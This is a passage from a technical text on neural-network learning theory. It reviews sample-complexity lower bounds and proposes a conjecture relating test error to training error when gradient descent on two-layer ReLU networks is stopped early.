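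Yu, Miao and colleagues prove one for networks that minimize the cross-entropy. For any width W₀, they construct a distribution that some network of that width classifies perfectly. If the number of examples is below

VC dimension × (1 − 4ε − δ),

then with probability 1 − δ, some minimizer has an error above ε. The VC dimension here is that of networks of width W₀, however wide the trained network is. With ε = δ = 0.1, half as many examples as the VC dimension are not enough to guarantee an error below 10%. The result concerns some minimizer, so gradient descent might still find a better one.

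The number of training examples needed depends heavily on whether the architecture suits the data. In one case they study, 1,000 equally likely points lie along a line, and their labels alternate between +1 and −1. With 50 training examples, some ReLU network minimizes the training loss but is at most 60% accurate. If the neurons compute a sine wave instead, 22 training examples are enough for a 95% probability that every network that minimizes the training loss is 100% accurate.

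Yu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar limit for methods that classify every training example correctly. Let M be the smallest number of parameters with which a network can fit any sample from the distribution. No such method can guarantee accuracy for every distribution from fewer than M² examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For some distributions, M² grows exponentially with the input dimension.

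None of these results shows what happens when a network does not fit its training labels. The limit for random-feature students covers networks whose training is stopped early, but it depends on the teacher's error, not the student's training error.

### A candidate conjecture

A lower bound for networks has to exclude spikes, specify the training method and assume a prior. The formulation below is new and adapts the linear regression theorem to networks that can change their features.

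Consider networks with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x/√d),

where m is fixed and at least 100.

- The data: the d entries of each input are independent bell-curve variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The true function is a network of this form whose weights are also independent draws from that distribution. Each label adds bell-curve noise of variance σ². The number of examples n and the dimension d both grow, and d/n approaches a constant γ > 1.
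- The learner: a second network of the same form starts from its own random weights, independent of the data and the true function. Its prediction is its current output minus its initial output, so it starts at zero. Gradient descent with very small steps adjusts all the weights to reduce the average squared error, and stops at a time T fixed in advance.

Let E(T) be the expected training error on the noisy labels and R(T) the expected test error against noise-free values. The conjecture is that, for every such γ and m, there are positive constants σ₀, c and C such that, for any positive σ below σ₀ and in the limit of large n,

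R(T) − (lowest R at any stopping time) ≥ C × E(T) whenever E(T) ≥ cσ⁴.

The threshold is therefore proportional to σ⁴, which is far below the noise floor when the noise is small. Above the threshold, the excess error grows at least in proportion to the training error. Both results match the regression theorem.

The comparison covers only different stopping times. A bound over all methods would be false, since a method could take the best predictor and add a spike at each training point. The random start keeps the learner from beginning at the true function. The condition γ > 1 ensures that the true function has many more unknown weights than labels, so the learner can't average out the noise as it could with a much simpler function.

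The kernel approximation gives some reason to expect the conjecture to hold for very wide networks. In this approximation, a network of this form has a built-in penalty of about 0.68 relative to the linear part of its kernel. The best penalty for a true function of this kind is about 0.36 + 4σ². For σ² below about 0.08, the built-in penalty is too strong, so by the reasoning of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, the test error should keep falling until the network has fitted every label. But at m = 100, training can change the features, and the approximation may fail.

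A proof would need to show that the best stopping time leaves a training error below cσ⁴, and that stopping earlier changes the predictions on fresh inputs, not just at the training points. In linear regression, the second claim follows because the same weights produce both sets of predictions. For a network, proving it would require a theorem that gradient descent can't confine the change to narrow regions around the training points.

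The conjecture would be false if, for even one choice of γ and m, the training error at the best stopping time stayed well above σ⁴ as the noise shrank. Researchers could look for such a case in simulations. Each time σ² halves, σ⁴ falls to a quarter. If the training error only halved, it would remain a fixed fraction of the noise floor. If that pattern persisted as n grew and σ² approached zero, it would refute the conjecture.
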